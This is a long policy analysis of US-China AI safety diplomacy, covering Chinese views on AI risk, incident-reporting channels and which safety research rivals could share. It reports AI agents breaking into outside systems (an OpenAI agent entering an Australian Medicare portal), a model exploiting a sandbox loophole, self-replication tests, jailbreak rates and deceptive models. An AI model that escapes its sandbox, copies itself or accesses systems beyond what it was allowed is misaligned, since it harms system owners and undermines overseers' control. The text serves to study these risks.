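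Beijing therefore already has a way to stop a model from reaching the public. Regulators could add tests for deception or hacking to the tests for forbidden content. Zhong's commentary also suggests rules for agents, such as clear limits on what they may decide and records that let people trace what they did. But tests just before release would have come too late to prevent either of the 2026 break-ins, as would an agreement that took effect only at release.

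Chinese officials have moved fastest on cybersecurity. When many Chinese users began letting an agent tool called OpenClaw run their computers in 2026, the government quickly warned them about leaks and weak security. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the head of China's main security agency issued what Chan calls a rare warning that enemies could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, citing the latest American models. An American security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. The company didn't release the tool, but Chinese officials must have noticed the threat.

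In July, Reuters reported that regulators were also considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits might keep criminals abroad from getting dangerous capabilities, since anyone can now download many Chinese models. They might equally be meant to protect valuable technology from rivals, and they would not make the models themselves more reliable.

The security services worry about AI in enemy hands at least as much as about AI that nobody controls. Writing in Qiushi in April, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six kinds of threat to China, including subversion, espionage and the contest between great powers over technology. According to the research firm Trivium China (2026), he said the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran showed AI's "tremendous impact" on warfare and civilisation. His examples included target recognition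 and support for commanders' decisions, where AI endangers an enemy by working as intended.

Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a think tank with ties to the intelligence services, published a similar argument on 26 November on the front page of the Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he thinks technology is advancing faster than institutions. He wants faster legislation on AI and a national network that uses AI to spot technological, financial and biological threats in real time. But his examples are deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms. He also accuses unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain their rivals.

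### Why companies may think the danger is distant

Chan thinks the main reason for China's calm is its shortage of compute. Companies in both countries are trying to use AI to build better AI, and many American executives believe this may soon speed up AI progress sharply. Chinese companies have fewer chips and are progressing more slowly, so they think that point is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and they concentrate on securing hardware and getting AI into the rest of the economy. If they expect no crisis soon, they have little reason to accept a slowdown, particularly while Chinese companies are trying to catch up.

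Yang's article gives some support for this from the Chinese side. He acknowledges that foreigners still control the supply of the most advanced training chips and that Chinese researchers have been better at improving known methods than at inventing new ones.

Chan also writes that Chinese models are nearly as powerful as American ones and probably pose many of the same risks. This is consistent with the argument about compute, because a company can match a rival's recent model without having the chips to run the thousands of experiments that automated research would need. Even if such a company is right that a runaway process is years away, it could still have an agent on its servers that can break into someone else's.

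According to Mint, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the type of risk that Americans were debating. He said that model makers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. Xu has a commercial interest in this, because Huawei makes the chips these companies would buy to speed up. Still, his point resembles Amodei's that researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of 2023. But a developer that waits to feel the danger will first meet it in a more powerful system and have less time to study it.

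Other evidence suggests that not all Chinese developers think self-improving AI is remote. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on it, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it. Chinese companies give jacquesthibs the impression that they increasingly believe in artificial general intelligence but not in superintelligence. If so, they may expect AI to help build AI quite soon but doubt that people would lose control of the result.

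Agents are harder to dismiss as a distant problem. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents and competing for users with nearly 1,000 large language models. Most of these models are far from the frontier, but a company can still use one to run an agent on a customer's computer.

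### How safe are Chinese models?

In the best-known comparison, an American government test of resistance to misuse, standard tricks worked nearly twelve times as often on DeepSeek's models as on comparable American ones. The test measured how easily a person can get a model to bypass its safeguards, but not how often the model ignores its instructions when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

An older experiment tested whether models could copy themselves. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in his newsletter. Researchers let two open-weight models run commands on a computer, told them "replicate yourself" and left them alone. Each model had ten attempts.

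| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers when testers use standard tricks | DeepSeek, 94% | Comparable models, 8% |
| Successful self-replication on command | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, 9 of 10 attempts | Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, 5 of 10 attempts |

The researchers asked both models to copy themselves, so the higher success rate of Alibaba's model in the second row means it was better at following the instruction, not that it was less safe. The sample is also so small that a gap of at least four successes would appear about one time in seven even if the two models were equally able. Both models are now several generations old. The test does show that an open-weight model from either country could already copy itself elsewhere when told to, which would make it hard to shut down if it ever did so unasked.

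In at least one more recent case, the American company Frontier Security found that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's agents behaved in a broadly similar way in July, but we can't tell from one incident whether Chinese models do this more or less often than others.

American assessments also tend to mix the question of whether a Chinese model is safe with whether it threatens America. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to American national security, but a model could pose that threat by obeying the Chinese army perfectly.

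There is good evidence that DeepSeek's models, at least, have been much easier to misuse than their American counterparts. There is much less evidence that Chinese models are more likely to act on their own, and the worst known break-outs involved American models. That may reflect differences in disclosure more than in safety. By Anthropic's count, few leading Chinese developers had published any safety results, so a Chinese company that had an incident like OpenAI's might not have disclosed it.

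### The scientists

Some of China's most prominent AI scientists are as worried as their Western colleagues. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, warned in 2025 that large models will start deceiving people once they are clever enough, and said existential risks deserved attention. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He said people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humans, and later suggested that it would see humans the way humans see ants. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

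Zeng has kept his place in official debate despite saying such things. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published his conversation with one of its commentators, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, or "Why the whole world is paying attention to superintelligence". In a research paper he shared with CBS News before the September summit, he wrote that the hidden danger of extinction was "growing by the day".

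The views of Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, are harder to determine. MIRI groups him with Yao and Zeng as someone who has expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but quotes only the other two. His recent article with Chen Ying, *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), also appeared in the People's Daily. It discusses how China can lead in governing AI, a less sensitive topic for the Party than extinction.

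All three men are leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI calls China's own AI safety institute. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but that is also when the Carnegie Endowment published the essay MIRI cites on its leaders, so the association may be somewhat older. The essay's title, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggests that scholars rather than a ministry took the initiative.

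The association calls AI governance "vital to the future of humanity" and wants every country to take part. MIRI does not describe it as having any power to inspect a company or hold back a model. The government can do so through its registration system. The association's influence therefore probably depends on whether officials listen to its leaders. Foreign scientists who reach an understanding with the association would still need a ministry to put that understanding into effect.

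Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers some guidance on how much weight to give Chinese experts' statements about AI risk. These experts avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but they have a good deal of freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Some may talk about AI risk partly to look like visionaries. Much of what they say is in Chinese, at events in China, with no publicity abroad, so it is very unlikely to be meant to deceive foreigners.

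Huang Tiejun, one of three other scientists the newsletter profiles, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and also signed the 2023 pause letter. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, arguing that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. His academy has produced little safety research, though. He has long expected human-level AI in around 2045, so he fits Chan's description of people who take the danger seriously but think there is time.

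Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because equal progress would make a 45-degree line on a graph. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Logogram is less impressed by his plan for making advanced AI safe, because several of its parts, such as understanding what goes on inside a model, are still research goals rather than working methods. SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's attempt to build safety in from the start, uses training that doesn't obviously differ from other developers'.

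Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, has been worried for longer. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while the machines were rudimentary. He also thinks intelligence conflicts with obedience, since an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem. But many Western researchers have reached the same conclusion about today's models.

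### Cooperation without a slowdown

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or grand agreement "might not be the right frame" for dealing with Chinese companies and officials. She suggested sharing good practice in cybersecurity, cooperating to keep AI from terrorists and people who want to cause economic turmoil, and holding low-level government talks on technical details. Chan would start even more modestly, with each side learning how the other sees the risks. Mint's columnist suggests that companies and researchers exchange information directly, because regulators struggle to keep up with the technology.

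Preventing accidents looks like the easiest place to start cooperating. An AI agent that escapes from a Shanghai laboratory is as likely to damage a Chinese company as an American one, and neither government gains from it. Cooperating on cyberattacks is harder, although officials in both countries worry about them, because each government partly fears the other's hacking tools. The two could agree to help banks and hospitals defend themselves against criminals while both kept improving their own cyberweapons.

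Chip controls complicate any attempt to go further. If Chinese developers feel safe because they lack compute, controls that hold them back will also delay their alarm. The delay may be short, since with Epoch's average lag of seven months, Chinese companies would by about February 2027 match the models that attacked Hugging Face. If one of their agents then breaks into someone's servers, Beijing will have the kind of evidence that changed Amodei's mind.

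## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The two governments have agreed to talk about the risks and benefits of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to do alignment research together, limit any model, or make deployment conditional on anything. Several of the more ambitious promises that American officials reported in November 2026 depend on one man's word.

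### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed AI risks and global governance. That November the two presidents stated that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed because China was set on narrowing the American lead, the news agency AFP noted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

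Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed on talks between the two governments. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a short account of his briefing by the state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention a protocol or non-state actors.

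The White House's text on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), doesn't mention AI, though it covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry. Perhaps the White House thought an agreement to talk was too minor to publicize.

Bessent's protocol does not appear in what the two governments announced in September. It would have been hard to carry out because Beijing would have had to stop its companies from publishing their strongest models.

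### What both governments put in writing

On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent suggested the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said chip export controls were excluded, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had told AFP in May that keeping chips out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere.

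The Chinese side gave no public answer that day. Its commerce ministry later described the meeting as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had also held a first round of AI talks in Geneva, 28 months before this meeting.

By the end of Xi's visit, Beijing had accepted the AI communication channel. Each government published its own list of results on 26 September. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), whose contents appear in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus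 on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

The two lists match closely on AI. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another round in the autumn, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Americans promised the next round "by November 2026" and the Chinese promised it in November.

Washington and Beijing differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry statement saying that it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry went on writing "artificial intelligence". The word itself matters little, but it lets us compare an American account of Xi's agreement with Beijing's own, and the American account claimed more.

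Xinhua also reported, separately from the eight outcomes, that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An AI incident on a military network might fall under either arrangement, and the published summaries don't specify which.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, but analysts thought the steps were useful because working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

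### What Bessent and Trump added in November

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. This goes further than the September lists, since testing practices are specific and views on risk can stay very general. But Bessent was describing an expectation, and he said the two sides were still setting up the incident channel.

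Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's official summary promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

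The next day Bessent was much more definite, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA points out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it doesn't mention the military.

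Bessent also gave more than one version. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This version would allow a general to approve an operation and then let an AI system pick the targets, while the first would require a person to take part in each choice of target. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved" either.

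Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, leaving humans present but not really deciding anything. The 2024 nuclear statement was far narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both presidents backed it.

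Trump made his own announcement on the same day as Bessent, telling reporters at the White House, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It noted that Trump was under pressure at home from a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Trump had also told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations.

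| Promise | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (May) | Bessent's interview; absent from the White House text | Confirmed by the foreign ministry |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | White House text | Foreign ministry text |
| Using the term "super intelligence" (September) | White House text | Ministry "respects" the American wording |
| Exchange of testing practices (10 November) | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Absent from the September summary |
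| Humans in major military decisions (19 November) | Bessent's interview | Xi spoke of human control in general |
| Joint guardrails (19 November) | Trump's remarks | A general promise of more AI cooperation |

Leaders often agree on things in conversation before officials write them down, so the last two promises may yet become documents. For military AI, however, we have only Bessent's recollection, although Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin put a statement about nuclear war in writing the same day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that they issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

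### Did the November talks happen?

This depends partly on what the two governments meant by the next exchange. The Korea Times interpreted the American wording as a reference to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the talks took place on 19 November and produced the promises above.

If they meant a separate session between officials, there seems to be no English-language report of one. A technical meeting could have taken place quietly or been reported only in the Chinese press. But the Board of Trade, which the two countries set up in the same series of summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry publicised it within a week. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions that meeting but no equivalent for AI. This is weak evidence that the officials had not met on AI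 by then.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By early December, English-language news reports showed no sign of an AI agreement being prepared for the summit.

### How an incident channel would have to work

Triolo told VOA that before the two governments could pass on warnings about serious AI incidents, both would need rules requiring their major AI companies to report those incidents to them. Fortune found no such requirement in American law, and Chinese officials learn from their country's registration system that a model exists, but not whether it has escaped from a test.

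OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal shows how much of the delay comes before any government is involved.

| Stage | Approximate time | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery of it | 8 weeks | Better monitoring inside the company |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's first email | 4 weeks | A duty to report |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed government channel |

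A channel between governments would have helped only with the last nine days. With China it might add a step, because the company would tell Washington, Washington would tell Beijing, and Beijing would tell the victim. A company that knows whose server its agent has entered should therefore also warn the owner directly.

Next, the two governments need to agree on a threshold. Bessent suggested in September that it be an incident that amounts to a national security event, which would leave each government to decide which of its own incidents qualify. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites, which would have covered both of the 2026 break-ins if the victims had been Chinese. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and that threshold would probably have excluded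 both break-ins.

If every minor incident went to Beijing, officials there might stop reading the warnings, but if only disasters were reported, the first message might arrive after the hospital had already closed. One answer would be to send a list of smaller incidents every month and call immediately about the rest.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can use the channel to warn its rival about an accident, but it is unlikely to announce an attack it has ordered. After an attack, the victim would use the channel to ask what happened, and the other government would need enough information from the company to give a believable answer within hours. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that involves nuclear command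 systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, has proposed a shared vocabulary of risks and response levels, which addresses the threshold problem fairly directly. Without common terms, one government could report a "loss of control" and mean an agent that ignored an instruction, while the other took it to mean an agent that nobody could shut down. Agreed levels would also help each side know how to respond to a message. For example, technical staff might exchange notes at the lowest level and alert their leaders at the highest. The two governments don't yet use the same name for the technology, so agreeing on such a list could take some time. It would still be easier than agreeing on policy, because defining terms doesn't require concessions from either side.

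Triolo says an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Treasury and trade officials currently run the talks. They have access to both leaders, but their role also ties AI to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense. That is more likely if its staff are not also negotiating tariffs.

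The last requirement is protection for sensitive information, without which Triolo thinks the channel won't survive. A warning is most useful when it explains how an agent got in, so that others can close the gap. But a full description of the flaws behind the Hugging Face attack, sent to Beijing before they were fixed, would have given Chinese state hackers a working method, and Washington would be tempted to exploit a Chinese warning in the same way. The sender could instead describe the traces an agent leaves behind and withhold the flaw until there is a patch. That protects the sender better than the victim, who can then find an intruder but can't yet keep out the next one. Companies also need protection, because they will report less if they expect their trade secrets to reach a competitor.

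The September texts and Bessent's speech settle almost none of this. As far as the public record shows, the two countries have not named the offices that would send and receive warnings, set a threshold or a deadline, or said how they would protect what they learn. They also have not announced that the channel is working.

### How far is this from solving alignment together?

The incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Exchanging testing practices could prevent some failures, because a Chinese company that learned a better way to catch a deceptive model could use it before release. The exchange resembles Knight and Singer's proposal and has the same limit, since a test finds a misaligned model but doesn't repair it. Tests just before release would also have come too late to prevent the break-ins of 2026.

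The September texts set no conditions on deploying AI, so they fall even further short of what people who want an international agreement first are asking for. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Days later, he promised joint guardrails. The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules made by many countries but is willing to make some with Xi alone. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, offered a similar reading, telling Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage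 risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. But any guardrail would have to control something, and Trump has not said which controls he would accept.

Chris McGuire suggested after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to. Sisson was a little more hopeful, and thought even a modest agreement in November could be a foundation for later ones. There is some evidence for each view. Beijing accepted the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, faster than it agreed to the nuclear statement. But Geneva was also supposed to be a beginning, and the two countries later had to start again.

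If the guardrails require developers in both countries to pass certain tests before training or deploying a more capable model, Washington and Beijing will have agreed for the first time on a condition for going ahead. A general statement about keeping AI under human control would only repeat what Xi and Bessent have already said.

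## Which safety research could rivals share?

In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, but he did not say how detailed the exchange would be. Officials could compare checklists, which would reveal very little. Engineers could also show one another how to draw out a model's most dangerous behaviour, but hackers in either country could use those techniques.

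*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate safer exchanges from riskier ones. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, who later co-wrote the Foreign Affairs essay proposing that the two countries share their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings.

### In parallel or together

The group uses "coordination" when parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, then work towards them separately, and "collaboration" when they do the work jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. In Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated by restating what they wanted from AI, without taking on any joint work. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together.

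People who want the United States and China to "solve alignment together" could mean coordination or collaboration. Washington and Beijing would be coordinating if they agreed that deceptive models were an urgent problem and each paid its own scientists to study them. Mundie's technical working group would have to collaborate, because its engineers would build one system. Coordination exposes fewer secrets, but if only one country makes the crucial discovery, the other doesn't benefit until somebody publishes or leaks it.

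Rivals have collaborated on sensitive technology before, sometimes to share the cost. Russia and the United States built the International Space Station with other countries, and several rival powers are paying for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Dangers that cross borders are a better reason to pool alignment research than cost, since the leading companies can afford their own research. In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, although they agreed on little else.

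### What a country could lose

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety, one of which is that the research improves AI capabilities worldwide. Cross-border work outside safety has already done this. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, introduced deep residual nets, which greatly advanced machine learning everywhere.

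Cooperation may also help the rival more than it helps the leader, either through the results or through the people and computers the rival gets access to during the project. This risk is separate from the risk of speeding up AI in general, because a discovery that speeds up both countries equally leaves the American lead where it was. Such a discovery would be acceptable to someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China, but not to someone who wants to slow AI down.

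A joint project may also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate whether a model could black out a city, researchers may need to know how the city's power grid is protected, and a foreign partner would learn this too. Finally, the partner may deliberately cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

The group then rates four kinds of safety work against these risks.

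| Kind of work | Improves AI worldwide | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

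### Verification and protocols

Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm claims, such as a company's claim about how much compute it used to train a model. Confirming a claim about a model doesn't improve the model, and rivals can limit the checks to properties they agreed on in advance. Bucknall and colleagues compare these limits to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

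Developing the mechanisms is somewhat riskier than the principle suggests. Engineers who build a check into a chip may need detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector counting processors may notice a data centre's security measures. A partner could also hide a flaw in a mechanism and use it to fake compliance later. The group proposes developing the mechanisms in public and paying people who find flaws. It also sees an advantage in joint work, since each government is more likely to trust a mechanism that its own experts helped to build.

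Shared protocols get the best ratings because they mostly put existing knowledge into writing. One example is a common definition of an "AI incident", which the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on still lacks. Another is a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. The two countries could agree on how strong the protection should be while each kept its defences secret, as countries already do with international encryption standards.

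Experts could start by comparing the safety commitments that Western and Chinese companies have already made, which wouldn't require access to anyone's models. Several Western developers have explained in published frameworks what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. By the end of 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed safety commitments drawn up by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

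The danger with protocols is mostly political. Governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products, though the group says such misuse is more the exception than the rule. It gives the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese companies largely pushed through an international body and that foreign companies in China then had to follow.

### Infrastructure and evaluations

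Bucknall and colleagues use "infrastructure" to mean the computers and software that researchers use to study safety. An international computing centre, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, could run experiments that universities can't afford. But the computers that train models for safety experiments can also train models for attacks. Sharing them lets each country see some of what the other does with them, which makes secret misuse harder.

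The risk is lower for software that only runs tests. It also seems low for research on how well monitoring systems work, which the group classes as infrastructure. American and Chinese researchers could study which kinds of misbehaviour monitors miss, without exchanging models.

Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester tries to find the most that a model can do, and the methods for doing this can also improve products. For example, researchers discovered that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Testers use the instruction to see a model at its best, but developers of some reasoning models have put it into the standing instructions of their products. Tests for weapons skills also require weapons experts, whose knowledge neither government will want to pass on, and anyone training a model to have a dangerous skill could use a reliable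 score to check whether the training is working.

Many other tests are harmless to share, such as those for false or biased answers. The risk probably varies more within each kind of work than between kinds. A joint test for false answers reveals less than a joint project on secure chips, even though verification, which includes the chip project, gets better ratings overall than evaluations do. So Bessent's exchange could be close to the safest row of the table if it covers when companies should test and what they should record, but close to the riskiest if it covers how to get a model to produce its best attack.

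### What the ratings leave out

Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, as they acknowledge. This may make protocols look better than they are, because an agreement that only records what everyone already knows is bound to be safe. A government choosing a topic also needs to know how much the research would reduce the danger from AI.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers some support for sharing protocols. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. OpenAI, for example, had monitors in July but wasn't running them on the tests that went wrong. A shared rule that monitors must be on during every test might therefore achieve more than even an excellent joint experiment.

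The ratings also come only from researchers at institutions in Europe or North America, and a Chinese group might judge the same work differently. It might see a count of the chips in Chinese data centres as a serious exposure of sensitive information, because Washington could use it to learn which of its export controls were failing. The ratings are judgements, so another group could easily rate an item one step higher or lower.

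The largest omission is alignment, meaning training a model to keep to its developers' intentions. The group chose four areas where cooperation was already emerging or had prominent supporters.

### When safety makes a better product

Alignment methods often improve a model's general ability as a side effect, which researchers call a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

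A developer using RLHF shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. From many such comparisons, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This steers the main model towards what people want, which is a large part of both alignment and what customers pay for, since a model that follows instructions is more useful than one that merely continues a text. The research on the alignment tax found that human feedback can weaken particular skills, such as translation, but the developer can still end up with a much better product.

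The side effect could be greater for more advanced systems. The Singapore scientists say that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are a leading obstacle to their use. If someone found a way to make an agent keep to its instructions for weeks without supervision, that obstacle would largely disappear. Factories, banks and armies would all want the method. If the United States shared it with China, it would be giving China a safer technology and also removing one of the main obstacles to its use.

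Governments may therefore be least willing to share the work that most directly makes models aligned. This is an inference from the group's framework, which doesn't rate alignment methods. But Blomquist and colleagues reached a similar view when they placed alignment among the safety fields most closely tied to capability.

It also makes one country's solution harder to spread. Rival companies will want a method that improves their products, but the leading country's government has a reason to keep it secret. If the method makes products worse, the government loses little by sharing it, but rivals have less reason to use it. The easiest method to spread would make models safer with almost no drawbacks or other benefits, and researchers can't count on finding one.

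However, governments may not get to choose whether a safety method is shared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is public, and researchers at Peking University published a version of it called Safe RLHF in 2023. If the next important method appears in an ordinary research paper, researchers in China can read it immediately. A method can stay secret only if the company that discovers it doesn't publish it, or if officials intervene before publication.

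Some ways of changing a model avoid the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends shared filters that keep information about weapons out of a model's training data. It describes careful filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release. Filtering also doesn't make the model better at anything, and both governments would gain if Chinese and American developers used a shared filter. But a very detailed filter would also show a weapons maker what to read, so the two countries might share the general method and keep their own lists. Filtering makes a model harder to misuse, but it doesn't stop the model from ignoring its instructions.

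### The lock on the bomb

Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues in the state newspaper China Daily that the United States and China could do joint research, report incidents and test models for weaknesses without having the same laws. He compares this to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety during the Cold War.

The closest historical parallel to sharing a safety method is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. It had good reason to, because a Soviet officer who fired a weapon without orders could have killed a great many Americans and started a war that neither government wanted. The Soviet leaders had just as much reason to use the lock, since it kept control of the weapons in their own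 hands, so the Americans didn't need a treaty or inspections to benefit.

Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, add that the exchange was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Something similar could happen with AI. Each government wants its own systems to obey it, and each would be safer if its rival's systems obeyed the rival. The group suggests that a state might share a technique that reliably stops a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the technique doesn't give away commercial or military secrets.

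Safety research is easier for rivals to share if it doesn't make the other side's system more capable. That condition is much harder to meet for alignment than it was for the early locks on nuclear warheads. A lock is a separate part that doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Developers align a model through training, so explaining how they did it may reveal how they built the model and help a rival build a more capable one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, cannot make a model safer without also improving it.

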